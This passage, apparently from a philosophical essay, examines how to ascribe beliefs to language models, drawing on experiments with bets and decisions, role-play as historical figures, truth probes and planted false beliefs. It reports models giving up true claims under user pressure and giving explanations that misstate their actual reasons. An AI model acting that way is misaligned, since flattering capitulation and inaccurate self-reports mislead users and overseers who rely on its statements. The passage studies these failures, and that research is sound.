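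So the argument mainly threatens beliefs that we infer from a speaker's choice among sentences she could truthfully have used, including beliefs she implies or hedges. Suppose a model says that a software package "may be unsafe". On one theory, its training has made it so cautious that it says "may" whenever its credence in the danger is above 0.01. On another, it says "may" only when its credence is above 0.3. A credence of 0.05 would explain the sentence on the first theory but not on the second. If the model's use of "may" follows no stable pattern, there may be no fact about whether its credence is 0.05 or above 0.3.

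This argument is much harder to apply to a plain answer that stays the same however the question is worded. Suppose a model says that 91 is not a prime number, whether the question is formal or chatty, in English or in Spanish, alone or in the middle of a longer problem. We would ascribe the same belief about 91 whether we took the model to be literal, informative or cautious. The model may use "some" and "may" erratically elsewhere, but none of these theories relies on those words to interpret this answer.

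Even a one-word answer can leave open which belief to ascribe to a model. If a model answers "Yes" in 700 of 1,000 conversations and "No" in the other 300, an interpreter could ascribe a belief with frequent lapses, a credence of about 0.7, or no settled view. The argument applies to such answers as much as to implicatures. Experimenters have to measure, question by question, how many of a model's plain answers would stay the same if the question were reworded.

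Even when a model gives the same answer on every wording, the interpreter still needs the pragmatic assumption that the model is sincere. Both theories of the exam reporter relied on this assumption. A model that merely recited the accepted answer about 91 could also give it on every wording. The interpreter would then have to check whether the model relies on the answer in a task, such as choosing a prime number for a program that fails without one.

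## Many decisions, one inferred belief

When a program needs a prime number to work, a model has a reason to act on its belief about whether 91 is prime. But one choice rarely identifies one belief, because desires affect choices too, as they did for the commuters with their umbrellas. An interpreter can learn more by giving the model many different choices that depend on the same uncertain question and checking whether the same degree of belief explains them all.

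In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They start from Goldstein and Lederman's predictive test for belief and ask whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts the model's other answers about the same case.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The researchers used 500 cases from each of three domains:

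- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, including age, blood pressure history and diabetes, and decides whether to screen the patient for chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, players with hidden roles try to vote out the werewolves among them. The model reads a transcript from one villager's point of view and decides whether to vote against a particular player.
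- **Social science.** The model reads about two conditions of a survey experiment and decides which one researchers should test further. The unknown is whether the average response was higher in the first condition.

For each case, the model answered sixteen separate prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve added a rule or payoffs. Such a prompt might instruct the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent, state that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

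Anyone who simply maximises the expected result would make the same decision in all three prompts. A bet that gains r points if won and loses 1 point if lost is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1 / (r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

Suppose a model screens a patient when the threshold is 5 or 10 per cent, but not when it is 20 or 33.3 per cent. A degree of belief of about 0.15 would explain this. We would then also expect the model to take the bet at 9 to 1, refuse it at 4 to 1 and report a probability near 15 per cent. If the model took the bet at 4 to 1 and refused it at 9 to 1, no degree of belief would explain both choices, because the bet at 9 to 1 is at least as good whatever the patient's condition.

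### The hidden number

In the statistical model, z is the hidden number. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher z represents a stronger belief, for example that the patient has the disease. The formulas use the logit of a probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds: logit(z) = ln[z / (1 − z)].

- **Decisions.** logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z). Here aⱼ = 1 means that on prompt j the model takes the action that suits the presence of the disease, such as screening. The number αⱼ measures how readily it acts on that prompt, and βⱼ, which must be positive, measures how sharply its choice responds to z.
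- **Stated probabilities.** These follow a Beta distribution with parameters z × φ and (1 − z) × φ. Its average is z, and a larger φ keeps the model's reports closer to that average.

A similar rule covers the verbal scale and the five ranges. The statistical model also assumes that the answers are independent given z. The researchers estimated all the parameters from four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

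The formulas need to be simple because a single number can encode anything if the rules for reading it are flexible enough. For example, its first sixteen decimal places could list the model's sixteen answers. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder makes the more general point that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so an interpreter needs a standard for how beliefs ought to affect choices.

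Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out such a standard in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked what must be true if a model is a roughly rational agent that holds the probabilities it reports. One condition is that as its probability for an outcome rises, its choices shift towards the actions that suit that outcome, which is why βⱼ must be positive. Another is that the reported probability contains everything the agent knows about the outcome. If a model reports a 20 per cent chance of illness for each of a hundred patients but recommends screening mainly for those who turn out to be ill, its choices reflect knowledge that its reports leave out.

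An interpreter can apply both conditions without knowing what the agent wants, but she has to assume that its preferences don't vary from patient to patient. Otherwise she could explain every choice as a desire to make that choice for that patient, without ascribing any beliefs about illness. In diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models' reports left out some of what their decisions revealed, though not much for the strongest models.

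### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder used two measures of success. Concordance is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model gave them different answers. Guessing would score 0.5. R-squared is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, and always predicting the average would score zero.

For the highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R-squared between 60 and 90 per cent, both when the researchers predicted decisions from stated probabilities and when they did the reverse. Weaker models scored much lower. Their choices moved in the right direction as z rose, but weakly and noisily, while the strongest models nearly followed a rule of acting whenever z passed a fixed threshold. Neither a second hidden number nor more flexible curves noticeably improved the predictions. A second number would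 have helped if, for instance, the models had a general tendency to say yes.

The researchers then tried to predict choices of a kind that the statistical model had never seen. In place of a separate αⱼ and βⱼ for each prompt, they used one shared pair and the threshold τⱼ that the prompt implied:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)].

The researchers could then estimate α and β from the prompts about thresholds and costs, and predict the bets. They also trained on two domains and tested on the third, then combined both tests. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R-squared was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models became much worse. Predictions for the strong models were also less accurate in one version, where the researchers inferred z from the likelihood questions alone and predicted decisions in Werewolf after training on the other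 domains.

These results are good evidence that strong models act on their estimates, but some of the predictions are easier than they look. Every prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A model that has to screen at 20 per cent will often estimate the probability in its reasoning and compare it with 20 per cent. Predicting that decision from the model's stated probability then partly tests whether it reaches the same estimate twice. An interpretationist can accept this, because using an estimate this way is part of what she means by acting on a belief. Still, the plain questions are a better test because they don't give the model a number to compare its estimate with.

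Another worry is that the answers may agree only because they concern the same patient. Two doctors who had never met would also tend to screen the same people, so one's choices would predict the other's. Smolin and Wilder have some evidence against this. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for several answers after each. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which passage preceded them. Decisions and reports that followed the same passage generally predicted each other better than those that followed different ones. The hidden number therefore reflects more than the facts of the case, though it may belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. These results don't rule out a storyteller, who would also keep the rest of the story consistent with its opening.

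### A 60 per cent forecast and a refused bet

Smolin and Wilder ask how to interpret a model that gives an event a probability of 60 per cent but refuses a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. The bet breaks even at a probability of one third, and at 60 per cent its expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so a model that believed its own forecast and wanted points should accept it.

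The model could still have a coherent belief about the event. It could have a belief of 0.6 and need a stronger one before it bets. In the formula for decisions, the model takes the bet half the time when z equals a threshold set by αⱼ and βⱼ, which need not be one third. The table compares two imaginary models, both with β set to 3.

| Degree of belief (z) | Accepts the bet if its threshold is 1/3 | Accepts the bet if its threshold is 0.7 |
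|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 21% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 98% |

The model with the threshold of 0.7 usually refuses to bet at 0.6, but its choices still depend on its belief. An interpreter who knows the threshold can infer a good deal about z from whether the model bets. If its decisions to bet were unrelated to its forecasts, β would be close to zero, and the bets would provide no evidence of a belief.

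Smolin and Wilder note that a dislike of risk could also justify a high threshold for bets. If the model weighs a lost point more than three times as heavily as a gained one, the bet is bad even with a 60 per cent chance of winning, because it breaks even at exactly three times (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2).

The researchers found such thresholds in practice. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent rule or costs. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, whose thresholds were also closest to the ones in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities. The number a weaker model gives when asked and its response to a bet may express the same belief on two different scales.

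### What fixes the scale

This explanation assumes that the stated 60 per cent is roughly right and that the bet is the outlier. That assumption comes from the rule that stated probabilities average to z. With this rule, the researchers treat each report as a sincere but noisy expression of the model's degree of belief. This is a pragmatic assumption, like assuming that a speaker who says "some" would have said "all" if she could.

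Without it, a rival theory fits the same choices. Suppose a model reports 60 per cent, bets at 2 to 1 only when its reports pass 70 per cent, and follows an instruction to screen at 33.3 per cent. Its percentages may be inflated. An interpreter who divides the odds behind every report by about 4.7 gets the second theory below.

| | Percentages at face value | Percentages inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Belief when it reports 60% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
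| Belief it needs to take the bet at 2 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Belief it needs to screen "at 33.3%" | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Both theories predict the same answers to all these prompts. According to the first theory, the model uses percentages as we do and is cautious about bets. According to the second, it bets exactly when it should, but it uses "33.3 per cent" for a belief of about 0.10, both when it reports its beliefs and when it reads instructions. Each theory ascribes one oddity to the model, so simplicity does not clearly favour either.

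The prompts about harms can decide between the two theories, because they mention neither percentages nor bets. A model told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one should screen once the probability of sickness reaches one third. If it starts screening when its reports are around 33 per cent, only its bets are unusual, and the first theory is better. If it starts only when they reach 70 per cent, its screening decisions agree with its bets, and the interpreter should suspect the percentages. For the strongest model, taking percentages at face value makes its reports, rules, bets and responses to harms fit together reasonably well. In that case the assumption is more than a convention, because a theory on which the percentages are inflated would have to assume several compensating mistakes.

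Without such agreement, an interpreter could still infer from the choices that the model believes more strongly that one patient is ill than that another is, and that it needs a stronger belief to bet than to screen. She could also still predict some decisions from others with the same success, since concordance measures only the order of the predictions. But she could not say that the model's degree of belief is 0.6. Even ranking the beliefs by strength requires assuming that "Recommend screening" means what it means in English and that the model prefers to screen people who are ill.

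Actual outcomes alone can't determine the scale either. If a model gives a set of events a 60 per cent chance each and only 24 per cent of them occur, its reports may overstate its beliefs, or it may sincerely be overconfident. Yamin and colleagues point out that someone can hold a badly calibrated belief in good faith.

For capable models, an interpreter often doesn't need the long questionnaire. Smolin and Wilder found that for the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers together, measured as concordance above chance. This supports asking the model directly, but concordance measures only ranking, so stated probabilities that rank patients perfectly could still all be too high.

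### Credence from the word "yes"

Another method reads a model's credence from the probabilities it gives to its possible replies. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that assents, including "yes", "sure" and "indeed". They call the total as(p). The total for replies that dissent is ds(p), and the credence is

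cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.50 to "yes", 0.06 to other ways of assenting, 0.14 to dissent and 0.30 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is the probability of assent divided by the total probability of assent and dissent, or 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8. The formula doesn't guarantee that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. If they don't, Hofweber and colleagues count this against the model's rationality, not their definition.

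The formula applies to any proposition and needs no bets or payoffs, but it depends on the model assenting to what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limit and say they measure only "revealed belief". Their method would fail for a model that can lie. Smolin and Wilder's method is less vulnerable to lying, because if a model misreported its beliefs while acting on them, its reports would not match its choices.

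Hofweber and colleagues also deny that every model whose replies yield a number has beliefs. On their view, falsity makes a belief defective, but not an act of imagination. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective if they predict the text badly, even if they represent the world correctly, so such a model generally has no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this. An interpretationist who counts only behaviour would disagree, because she would ascribe the same beliefs to two models that behaved identically, even if their training differed. But she could accept that rewarding truth tends to produce the behaviour she is looking for.

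Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject a formula of the same form because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which express attitudes to the proposition just as "yes" does. Hofweber and colleagues exclude these replies on purpose, so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. That is a good reason, particularly if the interpreter doesn't yet know what the model means by "probably". But if a model gives a probability of 0.97 to "probably", 0.02 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no", the formula assigns it a credence of 0.67 on the basis of 3 per cent of its replies.

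Keeling and Street see no clear rule for combining a model's probabilities for plain and hedged answers, such as 0.7 for "yes" and 0.12 for "probably", into one credence. They also object that the probabilities change when the same question is worded differently, so a formula based on one wording favours it arbitrarily.

### Whether there is any confidence to measure

Keeling and Street have similar doubts about the other common methods. The confidence a model states depends partly on chance, since it might have produced a different number. Asking many times and counting the answers reduces this effect, but the counts depend on the user's sampling settings, such as temperature. A model that says "yes" 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 would say it about 84 per cent of the time at 0.5 and 60 per cent at 2, with the same internal numbers. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature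 of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the possible tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the strength of a belief.

Smolin and Wilder's approach partly meets this challenge. They used a temperature of 1, treated a stated probability as one noisy measurement among several, and tested it against choices. Their three framings differed greatly in wording, but each had a fixed form. They did not reword each prompt in many trivial ways, so their results do not fully answer the objection about wording.

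More fundamentally, Keeling and Street doubt whether models have credences at all. They distinguish the mentalist view, on which a credence is a psychological state that helps to cause behaviour, from the behaviourist view, on which it is a number that one can derive from a consistent set of choices. They argue that scientists who talk about a model's confidence usually mean the mentalist kind, because those scientists hope to learn how the model works or to train it to report its internal states honestly. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, researchers can often use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true, but this does not show that the model represents how confident it is.

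An interpretationist can accept most of this. Her claim is closer to the behaviourist one. In 2024, two years before the experiment with the sixteen prompts, Keeling and Street said that consistent choices would be the right evidence for the behaviourist claim. She doesn't claim that z is written somewhere inside the model, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is. A mentalist can still ask what inside the model produces these results.

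### Choices that models explain poorly

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, strong models reported their probabilities well. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models were worse at reporting why they chose as they did. Freedman and Toni had four models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options with four attributes. For example, two drugs might differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them, each rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on every attribute. The model had to choose the drug with the better five-year outcome for patients and name the attribute that mattered most.

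The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate a weight for each attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1 and efficacy a weight of 1.5. If drug A is two levels safer and drug B is one level more effective, safety contributes 2 × 1 = 2 in favour of A and efficacy contributes 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 in favour of B. The weights predict that the model will choose A, and that safety is the main reason.

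Across the drugs and two other topics, the weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, compared with 69.2 per cent when all attributes were treated as equally important. But the attribute that the model named as its main reason matched the main reason according to the weights only 61.0 per cent of the time. In a version that replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named the irrelevant attribute. Their explanations were sensible but, if the weights are right, often wrong about why they made their choices.

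Some of the mismatch occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. In those cases, the model named a different attribute from the one with the largest calculated contribution 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent when one attribute stood out. In 314 cases of disagreement, the researchers also removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute with the largest calculated contribution changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of these cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the attribute the model had named. The calculated weights therefore explained these choices better than the models' own explanations did.

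Freedman and Toni call the result "superficial belief", following philosophers who tie belief to patterns of outward behaviour. They claim only a weak form of it, because the priorities were not fully stable across prompts and the tasks were artificial. The weights may also mix beliefs with desires. The prompt sets the goal, so a large weight on safety could express the belief that safety does most for patients, but could also come from a general preference for safe options.

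An interpreter should therefore not assume that a model that describes the world accurately also describes its own reasons accurately. If a model estimates a patient's chance of disease at 15 per cent and recommends screening "because of the patient's age", the estimate may be good evidence of a belief about the patient. To test whether age affected the recommendation, the interpreter should change the age and see whether the recommendation changes.

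### From one choice to a long task

Each of these experiments on choices lists the model's options and asks about one decision at a time. Smolin and Wilder's has a single unknown, and most of its prompts supply the payoffs, so the interpreter has a good idea of what the model is trying to achieve. A coding agent's next step, by contrast, may depend on its beliefs about the bug, the tests and the user's wishes at once. A high score on single decisions doesn't establish that anyone could separate these beliefs in a long task, and Smolin and Wilder leave this for future work. Their experiment also gave the models little reason to mislead anyone. Even in Werewolf, the model always took the side of a villager and never had to bluff.

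The method could still help with beliefs that a speaker only implies. Suppose a model has reported on several hundred software releases, writing "Some of the tests passed" in some reports and "All of the tests passed" in others. An interpreter could ask it to decide, for each release, whether to ship it, whether to call in an engineer, and whether to spend an hour looking for failures when finding one would save four hours. From these choices she could infer how strongly it believed that a test had failed, without assuming anything about how it uses "some". If the inferred belief were strong whenever the model had written "some" and weak whenever it had written "all", she would have good grounds for reading "not all" into its reports. If the belief were often weak after "some" as well, she would know to ask the model whether any tests had failed.

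## Role-play and pressure: whose beliefs, and whether activations can tell

A language model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies knowing about DNA, although the same model can explain DNA when it isn't playing a role. An interpreter who treated both answers as coming from one speaker would conclude that the speaker contradicts itself. She could instead ascribe one belief to the model and another to the Darwin character. She has to decide which answers belong to the same speaker before she can say whether a practice is stable.

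### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared what models say in character with how they represent the same claims internally. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Herodotus, and five types of character, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists no longer believe exists.

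The researchers induced the characters in four ways:

- a prompt that described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never gave the name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in character;
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure in which the model learns from a written account of the character's outlook and then from self-descriptions in the character's voice.

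For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow material, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics.

Activations are the numbers a model computes between reading a text and producing the next token. Sturgeon and colleagues read them with a probe, a small separate program that takes in some of the activations and estimates whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled its scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. They also tested the model's behaviour. In one test, they presented a false claim as the model's own statement, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model stood by it. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results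 for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in probe score for the false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

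After fine-tuning on answers in character, the model spoke fluently as Darwin but usually gave up his errors when questioned. If a statement was true and the character would have accepted it, the model stood by it 64.9 per cent of the time. Darwin believed both kinds of statement, so we would expect this difference if a speaker with modern beliefs is playing Darwin, but not if the speaker simply has Darwin's beliefs. The prompt described Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, which might explain why the model backed down, but not why it did so mostly when he was wrong. Someone who holds that the speaker has Darwin's beliefs would have to say that the historical characters were less sure of the claims that later turned out to be false.

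The role did leave some trace inside the model. When Llama was only prompted, its raw probe scores fell for every kind of statement, but for all fifteen characters they fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for falsehoods he would have rejected. The lighter methods produced no matching shift against modern truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected, but Open Character Training did on the larger model. That model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training. There is therefore a stronger case that a model trained this way disbelieves modern biology than that a model does when it has only been given a prompt about Darwin.

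The probe's scores need cautious interpretation. Training on answers in character raised the average score of outdated claims, such as the one about the aether, by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, which is high for false statements. This suggests that the probe partly measures how plausible a claim sounds or how often people have made it, a possibility that Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. They also presented each statement as the user's words, so the main results concern how the model represents sentences it reads, although presenting the statements as the model's own words changed the results little. The scores did predict behaviour to some extent. A model trained on answers in character stood by about 27 per cent of the claims scoring one standard deviation above the average, compared with about 7 per cent of those one standard deviation below it.

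### Five beliefs under pressure

A model can also reverse its answers when it isn't playing a character. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs that models protect because so much else depends on them, as counting and measurement depend on 2 + 2 = 4. They told models that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landings were fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models rejected all five claims at first, and the researchers kept arguing.

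The messages contained no evidence for the false claims. In some, the user questioned whether a system that has learned everything from text can know anything. In others, the user appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust them over its training data. In the rest, they criticised the model's way of arguing or exploited its earlier concessions. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one.

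Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in autumn 2025, and all of them capitulated, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends must trust each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 defended 2 + 2 = 4 until the user applied its general admissions about certainty to arithmetic. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted best. According to a supplement to the paper, these three kept all five beliefs, and GPT-5.2 did not capitulate in any of 65 turns. But the main paper says that every model eventually gave way. The supplement may describe only the standard sequence of messages, since the researchers used further arguments on the models that resisted it.

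They then gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and challenged it again about the Moon landings. After long pressure, it replied that it could not vouch for its own training and that, if it had to put a number on its credence in the landings, it would say 0.5. The researchers conclude that its earlier firmness did not reflect a stable view of the world. This is a single result about one claim, and the main paper implies that GPT-5.2 could lose the argument without the new personality too. Measuring the personality's effect would require sending both versions the same messages many times.

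The study was also not designed to measure how often models give in. It counted a model as having abandoned a belief if the model gave in at least once in five runs, and it did not test the same arguments on people.

Some of the capitulations may not have been assertions. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed to work within the user's perspective, but added that its answers would be commitments within the dialogue and not claims about the world outside it. The supplement lists this as a capitulation, although the study's rules exclude replies that a model explicitly presents as hypothetical or accommodating. Gemini 3 Pro declared that evolution is false. When the user then demanded a final statement without caveats, it refused and explained that it had been trying to fit in with his framework. These replies resemble Robin's remark when she read aloud from her worksheet. Whether an interpreter concludes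 that a model lost its belief or kept it throughout depends on whether they take its replies as sincere or as playing along.

It could help her decide if she asked a model that has agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 to add up a real bill for two items at £2 each. A total of £4 would suggest that it had been humouring the user. If it answered £5, it might believe the sum or might still be playing along, so she would have to make clear that a customer is waiting to pay.

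### Three candidates for the believer

Suppose a model, speaking as its usual assistant, says light does not need an aether. In another conversation, playing Darwin, it says the aether carries light. In a third, as the assistant again, it first denies that the Earth is flat and later says that it is. The believer could be the trained model, the single conversation or the persona, and how serious these contradictions are depends on which we choose.

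| The believer | The assistant and Darwin disagree about the aether | The assistant reverses itself about the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | One speaker, which is unstable or is pretending in one of the conversations | One speaker, which is unstable, persuaded or playing along |
| The single conversation | Two speakers, each of which may be stable | One speaker, which is unstable, persuaded or playing along |
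| The persona | Two speakers, each of which may be stable | One unstable speaker, unless the pressure has replaced the assistant with a new persona |

The case for treating the trained model as the believer is that much carries over from one conversation to the next. The Darwin character gave up his false claims more readily than his true ones, as though he shared the assistant's knowledge of science. Anyone who takes this view must explain the remaining disagreements between conversations as pretence or say that the model's beliefs are fragmented. Friedman and Duede mention the fragmented view, on which different contexts can bring out different beliefs in the same believer.

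One option is to treat each conversation as a separate believer, which is close to what Chalmers calls a quasi-agent, the bearer of quasi-beliefs. This accounts for memory, because what a user tells a model affects its answers for the rest of that conversation. But it also counts two conversations that open with the same Darwin prompt as two believers. An interpreter would want to treat them together, because what she learns from one helps her predict the other. A single conversation can also contain two speakers, which this option counts as one believer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Google's model Gemini a series of far-fetched roles and then told it that it could stop role-playing. It almost always dropped the character and described itself as Gemini in the same conversation.

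An experiment on the model Qwen3-32B favours ascribing beliefs to the persona. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained the model on invented documents which stated that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. Afterwards the model acted as though it believed the claim when its instructions identified it as Qwen3, but not otherwise. An interpreter who knew which character the model was playing would have predicted its answers better than one who knew only which model it was. The effect was smaller for harmful beliefs.

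On the persona view, GPT-5.2 and its friendly version are two speakers, and only the friendly one is easily persuaded to deny the Moon landings. This would remove the contradiction, but an interpreter could remove any contradiction by positing a new speaker whenever a model changes its answer. That interpreter would never find an unstable practice and could not predict what a model will say. A persona should count as a separate believer only if its past answers help to predict its future ones. The friendly GPT-5.2 has not passed that test, because its one reported capitulation does not show what it would say about the Moon landings if asked again.

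An interpretationist can choose different believers for different purposes, as people already do when they play games. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who has no patience with bards, and Callum plays a bard. Callum would say that Roberta wants to keep up the pretence and enjoy herself, and that she has beliefs about how the Queen tends to behave. The other players don't accuse Roberta of inconsistency, because they know which attitudes are hers.

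### Characters the model writes

If personas are like the Ruthless Queen, perhaps they do not literally believe anything. Fictionalism holds that personas, including the default assistant, are fictional characters that the model generates. *Fictionalism about Personas* contrasts this view with realism, which holds that a model that takes on a persona really has the persona's mental states, and simulationism, which holds that the model simulates the persona. The paper argues that realists cannot explain how training would produce such states, and that simulationism, taken literally, raises difficult conceptual questions.

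On the fictionalist view, "Darwin believes in the aether" is true in the same way as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street." Two personas who disagree are no more puzzling than two characters in a novel who disagree, and the author need not agree with either. The paper concludes from this that researchers who study a model's internals should distinguish properties of the model from properties of its characters.

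The fictionalist can explain what happens when the model plays Darwin, but has more trouble explaining how anyone would learn what the author believes. We can find out what a novelist believes by watching her vote, shop and talk to friends. If the assistant is also a character, almost everything a model does is part of a fiction. An interpretationist would therefore want to know what positing an author explains that positing a character doesn't. Darwin's selective retreat may be one example, since it seems to reflect the author's knowledge.

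Some characters can also do things that fictional people like Sherlock Holmes cannot, such as deleting a user's files. An assistant that operates a computer might delete a folder because, in the story, it believes that there is a backup. If there is no backup, the user loses her files. The fictionalist can reply that it is the model that acts, and that it merely writes the assistant's reasons. But if those reasons predict the deletion, an interpretationist has grounds for ascribing the belief that are as good as those she has with other agents.

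In an exchange reported in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers says that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it, and that realising and role-playing differ even in behaviour. The researcher Jack Lindsey replied that a model can also write John F. Kennedy's answers in an interview. It would be odd to say that the model realises Kennedy, and if it realises only its conception of Kennedy, that begins to sound like role-play.

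When Gemini's instructions stated that it was Qwen, another developer's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the identity without presenting strong evidence or using tricks. The effect disappeared when the instructions told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. The researchers conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself and did not merely start a role-play. If so, some personas are roles that a model plays and others are mistakes about who it is. The difference in behaviour may help an interpreter tell whether a model that says "I am Qwen" is sincerely stating a falsehood or playing a role.

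Her difficulty is that someone playing a part thoroughly enough will answer as a believer would. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. It suggests testing with harmful claims, which a model might refuse to play along with. This may help slightly, but not with harmless claims, such as those about the aether.

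### Four standards for an internal belief

If conversation cannot separate belief from performance, activations might. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argued that researchers should look for beliefs inside models because the behavioural evidence was thin. They said that models had no clear preferences and could not collect winnings from a bet, which ruled out the usual ways of measuring a person's credences. Smolin and Wilder's later success with imaginary bets weakens that argument. Herrmann and Levinstein's other reason still holds, which is that researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model but cannot do the same with a brain.

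They propose four standards for a representation that is supposed to be a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It marks mostly truths as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** Its verdicts fit together logically, extend to combinations of sentences and survive rewording.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
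- **Use.** The model relies on it in deciding what to output.

The more fully a representation meets each standard, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Much of this resembles how we interpret speech. Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with the principle of charity, and coherence is the same requirement for internal states that a stable practice places on a speaker's sentences.

Herrmann and Levinstein explain why no single standard is enough. An earlier team trained probes that seemed to detect what models believed, with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had found something other than truth. Even a probe that handles negation might be detecting whether a claim is true and easy to check online, or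 whether most Westerners believe it. These properties nearly always coincide with truth in the settled, factual sentences that researchers need for training and testing. They are also coherent, so the second standard doesn't exclude them.

While a model plays Darwin, an internal state that tracks whether he would have believed a sentence could be coherent, work across many subjects and guide what the model says. It would fail only the accuracy standard, because Darwin was wrong about the aether. A researcher who applies all four standards will therefore tend to find a believer with modern views, partly because requiring accuracy means looking for one.

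Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a character such as Darwin would have believed from those he would have rejected. The direction it found in the activations was almost at right angles to the one for truth. They use this to show that the truth probe was not merely detecting what the character would say. The result also suggests that the activations carry information about the character's outlook as well as the facts. Which of the two we call belief depends on whether we are asking about the model or about Darwin, and we can't determine that from the activations.

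### Why probes need behaviour

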